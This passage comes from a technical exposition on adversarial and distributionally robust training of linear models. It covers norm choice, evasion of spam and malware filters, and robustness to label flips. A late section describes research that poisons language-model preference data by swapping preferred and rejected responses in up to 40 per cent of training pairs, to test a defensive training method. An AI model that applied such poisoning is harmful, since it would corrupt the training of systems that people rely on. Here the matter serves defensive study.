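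The idea that an l1 adversary changes a single feature applies to linear models. For neural networks, however, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks are sparsest under an l_q norm with q near 1.3, rather than l1.

### Which weights each norm favours

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity and the second is less sensitive. The training data is a single input (1, 0.8) with output 1. Many weight vectors fit it exactly. For each ground norm, the table gives the one with the smallest penalty and its predictions when the readings are wrong.

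| Ground norm | Penalty | Weights | Prediction if both readings are 0.2 too low | Prediction if the first sensor reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | l1 norm | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Euclidean | Euclidean norm | (0.61, 0.49) | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| l1 | Infinity norm | (0.56, 0.56) | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The l1 penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, whichever feature receives it. A unit of weight on the first sensor adds 1 to the prediction and a unit on the second adds 0.8, so the model with the smallest penalty for a given prediction puts no weight on the second sensor. In larger problems, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the average loss faster than it increases the penalty. With the hinge loss and an order-1 ball, the penalty increases at rate ρ, so features that reduce the average loss more slowly than this get zero weight, which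 makes the weights sparse.

When w is nonzero, the slope of the Euclidean norm in the direction of feature j is w_j/‖w‖₂, which is zero when w_j is zero. Adding a little weight to a useful feature that has none therefore barely increases the penalty, so few weights end up at exactly zero. The penalty depends only on the length of w, so it shrinks the weights without favouring models that lie along an axis.

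The infinity-norm penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight, so the second sensor's weight can grow until it equals the first's without increasing the penalty. Demontis and colleagues note that strong regularisation of this kind tends to give weights that all have the same small absolute value.

If the two sensors were identical, the l1 penalty would be the same for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and every mixture of the two. Sparsity arises because some features are more useful than others, though a small difference is enough.

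### An example with 100 features

Two models each take 100 features as input. The concentrated model has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, while the spread model has a weight of 0.1 on every feature. Both weight vectors have a Euclidean length of 1, so the models' scores have equal variance if the features are independent and have equal variance. The adversary may perturb the input by 0.1.

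| Ground norm | Worst perturbation of the spread model | Fall in the concentrated model's score | Fall in the spread model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | All 100 features by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Euclidean | All 100 features by 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| l1 | One feature by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The concentrated model loses 0.1 in every row because the adversary can always change the one feature it uses by 0.1. The spread model is ten times as vulnerable as the concentrated one under the infinity norm and a tenth as vulnerable under the l1 norm.

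The gap widens as features are added. With 10,000 features and weights of 0.01 each, the spread model still has a Euclidean length of 1, but the same perturbation size lowers its score by 10 under the infinity norm and by 0.001 under the l1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive conditions under which a regression model's error under attack grows to infinity as features are added, even as its ordinary test error falls to zero. They trace this to growth in the norm of the weights. In other settings, they find that added features can make a model more robust.

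### Converting a radius from one norm to another

The example compares perturbations with the same numerical size, but equal radii are not equal threats. For any weights on d features,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

Equality holds on the left for the concentrated model and on the right for the spread model. An infinity-norm ball of radius ρ therefore does at least as much harm as a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, and at most as much as one of radius √d ρ. For a particular w, the Euclidean radius that does the same harm is ρ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. With ρ = 0.1, this is 0.1 for the concentrated model and 1 for the spread model. Because the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ depends on w, multiplying ρ by a fixed factor cannot turn one training problem into the other.

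For the l1 ground norm, the corresponding inequality is ‖w‖₂/√d ≤ ‖w‖_∞ ≤ ‖w‖₂. The worst perturbation in an l1 ball of radius ρ is therefore as harmful as the worst one in a Euclidean ball with a radius between ρ/√d and ρ.

The factor √d can be large. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses an infinity-norm budget of 3/255 and a Euclidean budget of 5 on images with d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and treats the two budgets as comparable. Since √d ≈ 388, the largest change in the infinity-norm ball has a Euclidean length of about 388 × 3/255 ≈ 4.6, so the Euclidean ball contains the infinity-norm ball. It also contains images in which 25 values change from 0 to 1, which is 85 times the change the infinity-norm budget allows for each value.

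A fairer comparison starts from the errors that the modeller expects. Here are three errors in an input with 100 features, all with the same Euclidean length:

| Error | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature off by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 features off by 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| One feature off by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the first error can occur, an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 covers it. An l1 ball needs a radius of 10 to cover the same error, which also lets the adversary change a single feature by 10. If only the last error can occur, an l1 radius of 1 is enough. An infinity-norm ball of radius 1 would also let every feature change by 1, so the spread model would face a penalty of 10, although an error of 1 in one feature can change its score by only 0.1.

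The lengths in the table are for one input, but the radius of a Wasserstein ball also depends on how common the errors are. If one input in ten has such an error, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the original and altered datasets is at most a tenth of the figure in the table.

Experiments compare trained models, so they need a different kind of fairness. A sensible design tunes the radius separately for each norm on held-out data, then tests all the models against the same attacks at several sizes. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports cases where a training radius different from the expected attack size gave a lower error under attack.

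### Evading spam and malware filters

Demontis and colleagues tested the link between penalties and attacks on linear support vector machines. They combined the hinge loss with five penalties: the squared Euclidean norm, the l1 norm, the infinity norm, the elastic net (a mixture of the l1 and squared Euclidean norms) and an "octagonal" penalty (a weighted average of the l1 and infinity norms). Their attacker knows the model and, after training, alters malicious samples within a distance limit to make them look as legitimate as possible.

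The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. Each of 200 features recorded whether a word was present, and the attacker could add or remove words. The malware data covered about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious PDF files, with 114 features that counted keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. For each dataset, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, trained on half and tested on the rest. They repeated this five times and measured detection performance at false-positive rates of up to 10 per cent as the attacker changed more features.

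In both applications, detection declined most slowly for the model with the infinity-norm penalty, which an l1 ground norm produces and which suits defence against an attacker who wants to change few words. The octagonal penalty was somewhat less secure but gave much sparser weights, which reduce the computation a filter needs. However, each model's settings were chosen by a score that rewarded accuracy, evenly distributed weights and sparse weights, so the results reflect that tuning rule as well as the penalties.

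They also altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that a classifier would label it an 8. The infinity-norm and octagonal models were more secure against a sparse attack with an l1 budget of 2,000, while the standard support vector machine and the elastic net did better against a dense attack with a Euclidean budget of 250. This agrees with the theory, but it is only one example. Comparing raw radii across norms is misleading. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an l1 budget of 2,000 can switch about eight of the 784 pixels from black to white, while a Euclidean budget of 250 can change every pixel by about nine grey levels.

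A norm treats an increase and a decrease of the same size alike, so it cannot represent an attacker who can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. In the PDF experiment, Demontis and colleagues measured the evenness of the weights by ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖_∞), which is 1 for the spread model in the 100-feature example and 0.01 for the concentrated one. The octagonal model had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but resisted attack better. They attribute this to the ban on removing keywords, because an attacker who can only add keywords lowers the score through negative weights and cannot exploit large positive ones.

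Features with a limited range also weaken the case for even weights. If the 100 features record whether words are present, each can change by at most 1. Suppose the attacker can switch any word in the direction that lowers the score. The concentrated model's score falls by 1 after a single switch and then falls no further. The spread model's score falls by 0.1 per switch, so it does better only if the attacker switches fewer than ten words. The two models do equally well at ten switches, and the spread model does worse beyond that.

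### Adversarial training of regression models

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues studied linear regression with squared loss and an adversary who can move every input by up to a radius ρ. They tracked how the weights changed with ρ on data from 442 diabetes patients with 10 features. Training against infinity-norm perturbations gave sparse weights that were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's. Training against Euclidean perturbations closely resembled ridge regression, except that a large enough ρ made all the weights exactly zero.

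A short calculation explains the resemblance. The adversary increases the absolute value of each residual e_i by ρ‖w‖_p, so the worst-case expected loss is

(1/n) Σ (|e_i| + ρ‖w‖_p)² = MSE + 2ρ‖w‖_p · (average of |e_i|) + ρ²‖w‖_p².

Suppose all outputs are positive, the features have mean zero, and each prediction is smaller in absolute value than its output. Then the residuals are all positive, and their average equals the average output whatever the weights. The worst case is therefore the MSE plus an increasing function of ‖w‖_p, so with the infinity norm, minimising it gives the same solutions as the Lasso with some penalty weight. On the diabetes data, the two methods stayed close even at radii where these conditions failed.

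The researchers also tested the methods on wheat, predicting a trait from the plants' genes. They tuned the Lasso and infinity-norm training by grid search and compared both with the smallest-l1-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. With 1,000 genetic features, the two tuned methods did significantly better than the exact fit. As the number of features grew, the three methods' performance became similar. With many features, the exact fit with the smallest l1 norm also had lower prediction error without an attack than the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

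They give a theoretical result for training with one norm and testing with another. If the model is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm and faces infinity-norm perturbations of size ρ at test time, its root mean squared error rises by at most

ρ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d · ρ‖w‖₂.

The factor √d would disappear if the test perturbations were Euclidean. It is an upper limit that the spread model reaches, unlike the concentrated one, so a mismatch of norms is most dangerous when training has spread the weights over many features.

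In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) examine whether adding a penalty to adversarial training helps. They analyse linear classifiers on Gaussian data as the numbers of samples and features grow in a fixed ratio. A penalty based on the dual norm of the perturbation can significantly improve both accuracy and robustness compared with other penalties. When data is scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the perturbations get larger.

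### A fixed allowance or an average budget

These training methods give every input the same allowance, as a Wasserstein ball of order infinity does, whereas a ball of finite order limits only an average. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, express both adversaries in one formula. For squared loss and any order r from 2 upwards, the worst-case expected loss is the maximum of

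(1/n) Σ (|e_i| + t_i‖w‖_p)²

over all distances t_i ≥ 0 for which the average of t_i^r is at most ρ^r. At order infinity, every t_i equals ρ. Order 2 with the infinity norm leads back to the square-root Lasso.

When the squares are expanded, the cross term is 2ρ‖w‖_p times the average absolute residual at order infinity, and 2ρ‖w‖_p times √MSE at order 2. The two cross terms are equal if all the residuals have the same absolute value. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the cross term at order infinity is about 80 per cent of the one at order 2. The gap is much larger when a model fits most samples well and a few badly. For example, if 99 of 100 residuals are zero and the last is 10, the average absolute residual is 0.1 and √MSE is 1. With ρ‖w‖_p = 0.1, the worst-case loss is then 1.03 at order infinity and 1.21 at order 2.

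Stefansson and colleagues ran simulations with an infinity-norm ground metric at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity. One simulation had 10 independent features, five with a true weight of 3 and five with a true weight of zero, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions fell roughly in proportion to 1/n at every order. In another simulation, with two correlated features, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The order made little difference in either. This is unsurprising with normal noise, because a small change in radius would offset most of the 20 per cent gap between the cross terms. The researchers suggest looking for data on which the order matters more. Judging by the formulas, data with a few very large residuals are likely candidates.

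The order also affects when training fits the data exactly, which is possible if there are more features than samples. Suppose a model leaves a residual of e on one sample and fits the rest perfectly. At order infinity, this adds a cross term of 2ρ‖w‖_p|e|/n to the worst-case loss. At order 2, the adversary moves the whole budget to that sample and the cross term is 2ρ‖w‖_p|e|/√n, which is √n times as large. Leaving a sample unfitted therefore increases the worst-case loss more at order 2. Consistent with this, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the largest radius at which an exact fit remains optimal is at least as large at order 2 as at any higher order, and typically larger.

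For classification, the two adversaries can disagree about whether there is any penalty at all. With the hinge loss and a fixed allowance, the worst-case expected loss is the average of

max(0, 1 − margin + ρ‖w‖_p).

Suppose that ρ‖w‖_p = 0.4 and that two samples have margins of 3 and 0.5. The average loss is 0.25. If each sample has a fixed allowance, the first still has zero loss and the second's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average becomes 0.45. An order-1 adversary uses the first sample's share on the second, whose loss rises to 1.3, so the average becomes 0.65. If both margins were at least 1.4, the fixed allowance would add nothing, but the order-1 penalty would still be 0.4.

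If a linear model classifies every training point correctly despite perturbations within a fixed allowance, multiplying its weights by a large enough number reduces its worst-case hinge loss to zero. Many models can reach zero this way, so the objective no longer selects a sparse one.

When the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, as the logistic loss does, the training algorithm influences the direction of the weights. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that, with the exponential loss and very small training steps, gradient descent approaches the direction of the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that still classify the perturbed training points correctly. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, does the same for the l1 norm. In their simulations with Gaussian data, gradient descent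 generalised worse than coordinate descent under infinity-norm perturbations, although the two were similar without perturbations. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) extends the theory of gradient descent to the logistic loss with any constant step size, and proves that the limiting direction depends on the perturbation radius. A modeller who trains by gradient descent against infinity-norm perturbations should therefore not assume that the weights will be sparse. An explicit l1 penalty, such as the one an order-1 ball produces, does not vanish when the margins are large.

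### Sparsity and robustness

In the 100-feature example, when all features have small errors, the concentrated model loses a tenth as much as the spread model in the worst case. But the worst case requires every error to have the harmful sign. If each feature instead receives an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the change in the score has a standard deviation of 0.1‖w‖₂. This is 0.1 for both models, so sparsity gives no advantage against these errors, although sparse models are sometimes described as robust in general.

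Errors with a common cause fall between these cases. If a change in temperature raises every reading by 0.1, the spread model's score rises by 1 and the concentrated model's by 0.1. If half of the spread model's weights were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the effects would cancel and its score would not change. Sparsity therefore helps most against a deliberate adversary, or against shared errors that happen to align with the signs of the weights.

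Whether a sparse model also predicts well depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error of linear classifiers under infinity-norm perturbations. They assume that some true linear model classifies every point correctly even after perturbation. An input or weight vector is dense if most of its entries are well away from zero, and sparse if only a few are. The table shows which kind of penalty has the better bound.

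| True weights | Inputs | Very small perturbations | Larger perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Dense | l1 | l1 |
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | l1 |
| Dense | Dense | Euclidean, slightly | Similar |
| Dense | Sparse | Euclidean | Euclidean |

The last row shows that infinity-norm perturbations do not always call for an l1 penalty. When the true model needs many features, its l1 norm is large, so a learner that limits the l1 norm needs a higher limit. Sparse inputs have a small Euclidean length, which improves the bound for the Euclidean penalty. The comparison is between upper bounds, and the actual errors could rank differently.

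*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proposes a processing step that makes inputs sparse before they reach a linear classifier. On handwritten digits, this reduced the effect of infinity-norm perturbations. The defence relies on structure in the images and does not require the classifier to have sparse weights.

Sparse weights are most clearly a disadvantage when one of the few features in use is wrong. In the two-sensor example, the sparse model predicts 0 when the first sensor fails, while the other two models still predict about 0.4. With 100 features, if the one reading that the concentrated model uses is wrong by 5, that model's score changes by 5 and the spread model's score changes by 0.5.

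How much this matters depends on which reading fails. If all 100 readings are equally likely to fail, the concentrated model's score changes by 5 in only one case out of 100, while the spread model's score changes by 0.5 every time, so the average squared change is 0.25 for both. On a sample with a margin of 1, only the concentrated model can make a mistake, and it does so in at most 1 per cent of cases. On a sample with a margin of 0.3, an error with the harmful sign in any reading makes the spread model misclassify the sample, while the concentrated model still makes a mistake in at most 1 per cent of cases. The concentrated model does much worse if an attacker chooses the reading, or if the most informative sensor is also the least reliable, because the error then falls on the one feature it uses.

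## The cost of changing outputs

Outputs can be as unreliable as inputs. Clerks mistype house prices, and people disagree about which emails are spam. To let the adversary change outputs too, the modeller needs a ground metric that assigns a finite distance to such changes. Making this distance small weakens the regularisation in regression and penalises overconfident models in classification.

### Regression with a joint norm

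The prediction error is the inner product of the data pair with a longer weight vector:

w·x − y = (w, −1)·(x, y).

If one norm measures changes to the whole pair, the fixed-output derivation therefore carries over with (w, −1) in place of w. A star marks the dual of whichever norm is in use, so ‖w‖_* goes with a norm on inputs and ‖(w, −1)‖_* with a norm on pairs. For an order-1 ball, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain

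worst-case expected loss = average loss + ρ · lip(L) · ‖(w, −1)‖_*.

In *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chen and Paschalidis (2017) derive the same penalty for the absolute error. They wanted to find patients whose radiation dose from a CT scan was abnormally high for their characteristics and type of exam.

The table shows what the penalty becomes under three joint norms.

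| Joint norm | Adversary's best move of length 1 | Dual norm of (w, −1) | Value for w = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Every feature and the output by 1 | ‖w‖₁ + 1 | 5 |
| Euclidean | Each in proportion to its entry in (w, −1) | √(‖w‖₂² + 1) | 3.32 |
| l1 | Only the one with the largest entry | max(‖w‖_∞, 1) | 3 |

Under the joint infinity norm, the adversary can change the output without changing the inputs any less. This adds ρ · lip(L) to the worst-case loss of every model, so the best w is the same as with an ordinary l1 penalty. Likewise, the objective of the order-2 problem with squared loss becomes √MSE + ρ‖w‖₁ + ρ, which has the same solutions as the square-root Lasso that Blanchet and colleagues derived with a penalty on w alone.

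The constant does matter to a modeller who reports the worst case as an error estimate. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the average absolute error under any distribution in the ball is within ρ‖(w, −1)‖_* of the training average. With w = (3, −1), ρ = 0.1 and a training average of 1.6, the range is 1.1 to 2.1 under the joint infinity norm and 1.2 to 2.0 with exact outputs.

The joint Euclidean norm changes the fitted model itself. Suppose that the training data are the two points (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which a single weight of 2 fits exactly. For weights between 0 and 2, the average absolute error is 2 − w. At a radius of 1.25:

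| Ground metric | Penalty | Best w |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | 1.25w | 0 |
| Joint infinity norm | 1.25(w + 1) | 0 |
| Joint Euclidean norm | 1.25√(w² + 1) | 1.33 |

Reducing w from 2 increases the training error at a rate of 1. The first two penalties fall at a rate of 1.25, so the best w is zero. The Euclidean penalty falls at a rate of 1.25w/√(w² + 1), which drops to 1 at w = 4/3, so the best w is 4/3. When the weights are small, the adversary uses most of the budget to change the output, so shrinking the weights further gives little protection. The slope of this penalty is zero at w = 0, so no finite radius sets all the weights to zero unless zero weights already minimise the average loss.

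A joint norm depends on the units of the output as well as those of the features. Chen and Paschalidis therefore allow a weighted Euclidean norm on the pair, for data whose coordinates differ greatly in scale. The simplest version multiplies only the output by a constant c:

- ‖(x, cy)‖_∞ gives ‖w‖₁ + 1/c, so c affects the worst-case loss but not the fitted model.
- ‖(x, cy)‖₂ gives √(‖w‖₂² + 1/c²), so c affects both.

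In the Euclidean case, the penalty is close to ‖w‖₂ when ‖w‖₂ is much larger than 1/c. When ‖w‖₂ is much smaller than 1/c, the penalty is close to 1/c + (c/2)‖w‖₂², which is a constant plus the squared penalty of ridge regression. As c grows, the transport cost of changing an output rises and the penalty approaches ‖w‖₂, its value when outputs are treated as exact.

### A separate price for the output

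Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also consider a metric that adds the two costs:

d((x, y), (x', y')) = ‖x − x'‖ + κ|y − y'|.

Suppose that the adversary has a budget of 1 and spends a share s of it on the input. This changes the prediction error by up to s‖w‖_*. The rest of the budget moves the output by (1 − s)/κ, which changes the error by the same amount. The total is

s‖w‖_* + (1 − s)/κ.

Since this is linear in s, the adversary does best by spending everything on the input or everything on the output. The dual norm is therefore

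‖(w, −1)‖_* = max(‖w‖_*, 1/κ).

With κ = 0.5, a unit of budget moves the output by 2, so the penalty is flat until ‖w‖_* passes 2. For ρ = 0.1 and a loss with a steepest slope of 1:

| ‖w‖_* | Penalty with κ = 0.5 | Penalty with exact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the model with the lowest average loss has a dual norm of at most 2, it also minimises the worst-case loss at any radius. In the two-point example, the best weight stays at 2 for every ρ when κ = 0.5. When κ = 1 and ρ = 1.25, the best weight is 1, the point where the penalty becomes flat.

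A lower κ therefore gives the adversary more power but regularises the model less, because no choice of w protects against an error in y. If the output moves by 1, the prediction error changes by 1 whatever the weights are. A modeller who lowers κ to make a regression model more cautious will get weights that are the same or larger.

### Flipping labels

In classification, the adversary either flips a label, at a cost of κ, or leaves it alone. A flip turns the margin m into −m and the loss L(m) into L(−m). The increase in loss depends on the model, unlike the increase from an output change in regression, because a flip raises the loss more when the model is more confident in the original label.

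The duality argument extends to this case. As before, moving an input brings no net gain once the multiplier λ is at least lip(L)‖w‖_*, and this holds whether or not the label flips. A flip costs κλ, so the best the adversary can do on sample i is the larger of L(m_i) and L(−m_i) − κλ, where m_i = y_i w·x_i. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues write the training problem as

minimise λρ + (1/n) Σ s_i over w, λ and s_1, …, s_n

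subject to, for every sample i,

L(m_i) ≤ s_i,
L(−m_i) − κλ ≤ s_i,
lip(L)‖w‖_* ≤ λ.

This is a convex problem, so standard solvers can handle it.

For the logistic loss, the gain from a flip is simply the margin:

log(1 + exp(m)) − log(1 + exp(−m)) = m.

A flip is therefore profitable exactly when m_i > κλ, and the worst-case expected loss of a fixed model is

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + min over λ ≥ ‖w‖_* of { λρ + (1/n) Σ max(0, m_i − κλ) }.

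Raising λ by one unit adds ρ to the expression in braces and subtracts κ times the share of samples with margins above κλ. The best λ is therefore ‖w‖_* if that share is already at most ρ/κ there. Otherwise, it is the smallest λ that brings the share down to ρ/κ or below. This ratio is the share of the data whose labels the adversary could flip with the whole budget.

Take five samples with margins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let ‖w‖_* = 2.

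| ρ | κ | Best λ | What the adversary does | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6 to 8 | Flips the sample with margin 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | Flips half the mass of that sample | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | Moves inputs only | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Flips that sample and moves inputs | 1.2 |

Every flip uses the same amount of the budget, so the adversary starts with the samples that the model classifies most confidently. In the second row, the margin of 4 equals κλ, so the adversary's gain from flipping any part of the sample equals the penalty, and it flips as much as the budget allows.

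For a given λ, a sample's contribution to the objective falls as its margin grows to κλ and rises after that, whereas in ordinary regularised logistic regression a larger margin always lowers the sample's loss.

When κ is at most 2ρ, the adversary can flip the label on half the mass of every sample, which makes the labels random. No model can then have a lower worst-case loss than w = 0, which is useless for prediction.

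At the other extreme, κ = ∞ rules out label flips and gives back the ordinary norm penalty. For logistic loss, a finite κ has the same effect if it is at least the norm of the largest input. By Hölder's inequality, no margin exceeds ‖w‖_*‖x_i‖, so allowing flips then does not increase the worst-case loss. Ordinary regularised logistic regression thus corresponds to any κ for which flipping a label has at least the transport cost of setting all the features of the largest input to zero.

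### The assumption of exact outputs

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object to κ = ∞ because it treats output measurements as exact, which they consider untenable in most applications. In regression, every distribution in the ball must also have the same outputs as the training sample, in the same proportions. If the sample contains three houses that sold for £200,000, £250,000 and £310,000, the adversary can change the houses' features within its budget, but a third of the houses must still sell at each price. The researchers call this model of the data counterintuitive and find finite values of κ more appealing.

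For regression, this is an objection to one interpretation of the penalty, and the penalty itself survives it. Suppose that the ground metric charges only for the larger of the two changes:

d = max(‖x − x'‖, κ|y − y'|).

The adversary can then use the full allowance on the input and the output at once, and the dual norm is ‖w‖_* + 1/κ. Ordinary regularisation also minimises this worst case, for any input norm and any κ, so a modeller who believes that the outputs contain errors can still use it.

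The choice of κ matters more in practice for classification, and reliable labels are a good reason to keep it infinite. A lender knows whether a past borrower repaid, and a laboratory test may settle a diagnosis. Guarding against flips in such data makes the model less confident in order to resist errors that hardly ever occur. It can also displace protection against errors in the inputs. In the first two rows of the five-sample table, λ is greater than ‖w‖_*, so the adversary uses the whole budget on flips. The input norm then drops out of the objective, and a small change in ‖w‖_* does not affect the worst case.

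Making κ finite also does not show which labels are already wrong. A mislabelled training sample usually has a negative margin, so the adversary gains nothing by flipping its label back. The sample keeps its full weight in the average loss, although smaller margins elsewhere limit how badly the model can fit it.

### Experiments with different label costs

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues varied κ in linear support vector machines that distinguish similar handwritten digits (1 from 7, 3 from 8, and 4 from 9). They trained the models on 500 images, measured input changes in the infinity norm and averaged the results over 100 random splits. They tested κ at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and ∞, and report that 0.25 gave the highest test accuracy at every radius and that accuracy fell significantly on either side. With pixel intensities between 0 and 1, κ = 0.25 means that flipping a label counts as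 the same distance as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range.

With κ = 0.25, the best accuracy was only slightly higher than with κ = ∞, but accuracy stayed near its peak over a much wider range of radii, which should make ρ easier to tune. These comparisons used the test images to find the best settings, which a modeller could not do in practice.

They therefore repeated the comparison with all settings chosen by cross-validation on the training images. This time they used the Euclidean norm and kernels, which let a linear method fit nonlinear functions. Tuning κ raised accuracy from 95.2 to 97.0 per cent for distinguishing 3 from 8 with a polynomial kernel, and from 95.0 to 96.5 per cent for 4 from 9. In the other seven combinations of digits and kernel, the gain was between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points.

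A broader test covered ten standard datasets and three input norms, again with linear models. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of positive above negative cases and 50 for a random one. The tuned κ did better than κ = ∞ in 24 of the 30 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one, although the paper describes its advantage as consistent across all the datasets. Most gains were below one point. The largest, from 61.5 to 64.6, was on a thoracic surgery dataset where scores varied by more than six points between splits.

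In an object-recognition experiment with 20 categories, tuning κ raised the mean average precision from 69.9 to 70.7. Four categories account for nearly all of this gain, with improvements of 1.7 to 5.3 points. Precision fell slightly in five categories and did not change in four. The evidence suggests that κ is worth tuning over a grid that includes ∞, but it gives little reason to expect a large improvement on a new dataset.

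### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the logistic loss to a margin. The margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to a reference model. An annotator's mistake then amounts to a flipped label.

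*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends DPO with separate transport costs for prompts and labels. The cost of changing a prompt is half the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model. Changing the responses has infinite cost, and flipping a label has a cost of 1. The method also guards against shifts in the mix of user groups by giving more weight to groups with high losses.

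They give prompts and labels separate balls, each with its own radius, instead of adding these costs together in a single ball. The modeller therefore does not have to decide how much embedding distance is equivalent to one flipped label. The adversary can use both radii in full at the same time.

The label radius ρ_S applies to each comparison separately and lets the adversary flip up to a share ρ_S of its mass. Since a flip adds m to the logistic loss, the worst case for a comparison with margin m is

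log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ_S · max(0, m).

Without the second term, a larger margin would always lower the loss. The term puts the minimum loss at a margin of log((1 − ρ_S)/ρ_S), which is about 4.6 for ρ_S = 0.01, 2.9 for 0.05 and 1.4 for 0.2. When ρ_S is 0.5 or more, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero.

An adversary can raise the loss more when its flipping budget is pooled across comparisons than when each comparison has its own limit. For margins of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, flipping a fifth of the mass of each comparison raises the average loss by 0.4. An adversary who can flip the same total mass anywhere can concentrate on the comparison with the largest margin and raise the average loss by 0.8.

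The label term has this exact formula, but the prompt term needs an approximation. Jian and Yang fix the multiplier in advance, cap the perturbation of each prompt and search for the worst perturbation with a single gradient step.

Their main experiment used short social-media texts. A reward model scored responses for fear and anger, and these scores, rather than human judgements, determined which response counted as preferred. For the preference shift, the weight on anger rose from 0.2 in training to 0.8 in testing. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. The table gives the percentage of comparisons ranked correctly by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 0.5 billion parameters.

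| Training method | No shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | Group, prompt and preference shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Label protection only | 85.6 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Prompt protection only | 85.9 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Full method | 87.0 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

The full method was the most accurate in every column, although the results come from three runs and some of the standard deviations are around one point. Under the preference shift, prompt protection helped more than label protection. This is understandable, because the test criterion changed systematically from fear towards anger, and a small allowance of flips on every comparison describes such a change poorly. Across four models with up to 3 billion parameters, the full method's average gain over DPO on shifted data ranged from 1.1 to 5.2 points.

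Jian and Yang tested label protection more directly by poisoning the training data. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10 to 40 per cent of the training pairs, kept the test data clean and turned off the prompt and group protection. rDPO, which corrects the loss for random flips, did best when the pairs were chosen at random. When they instead chose the pairs with the largest reward-model margins, their own method did best at the higher poisoning rates. That attack resembles the worst case for logistic loss, in which the adversary flips the most confidently classified samples first.

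The label radius needs tuning, as κ does. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.4 after DPO and 77.6 with prompt and group protection alone. Adding a label radius of 0.005 raised the score to 79.6, but a radius of 0.01 brought it back to 77.5. In a timing test on a 1-billion-parameter model, label protection added only about one minute to training time, compared with about ten minutes for prompt protection.

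## Weighted and learned ground metrics

If a lender predicts default from a borrower's age in years and income in dollars, an unweighted norm treats a change of one year and a change of one dollar as the same distance. A weighted metric gives each feature its own weight, which the modeller can set by hand or learn from data.

### Standardising as a choice of metric

Many modellers avoid the problem of units by standardising. If s_j is the standard deviation of feature j, the Euclidean distance between two standardised inputs is √(Σ (Δ_j/s_j)²), where Δ_j is the change in the original units. Changing feature j alone by one unit therefore moves an input a distance of 1/s_j. If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and $20,000 for income, the adversary must move an input as far to change age by 12 years as to change income by $20,000.

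These distances no longer depend on the units, but they reflect how much people differ from one another, which may have little to do with how wrong a record could be. A lender who copies ages from passports and takes incomes from a phone interview has good reason to trust the ages more, whatever the two standard deviations are.

Standardising can also have odd effects on features that record whether a word is present. If a word occurs in 1 per cent of emails, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so adding it to an email is a move of length about 10. Adding a word that occurs in half of all emails is a move of length 2. The move is five times as long for the rare word, although a spammer can type either word just as easily.

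### From prices to penalties

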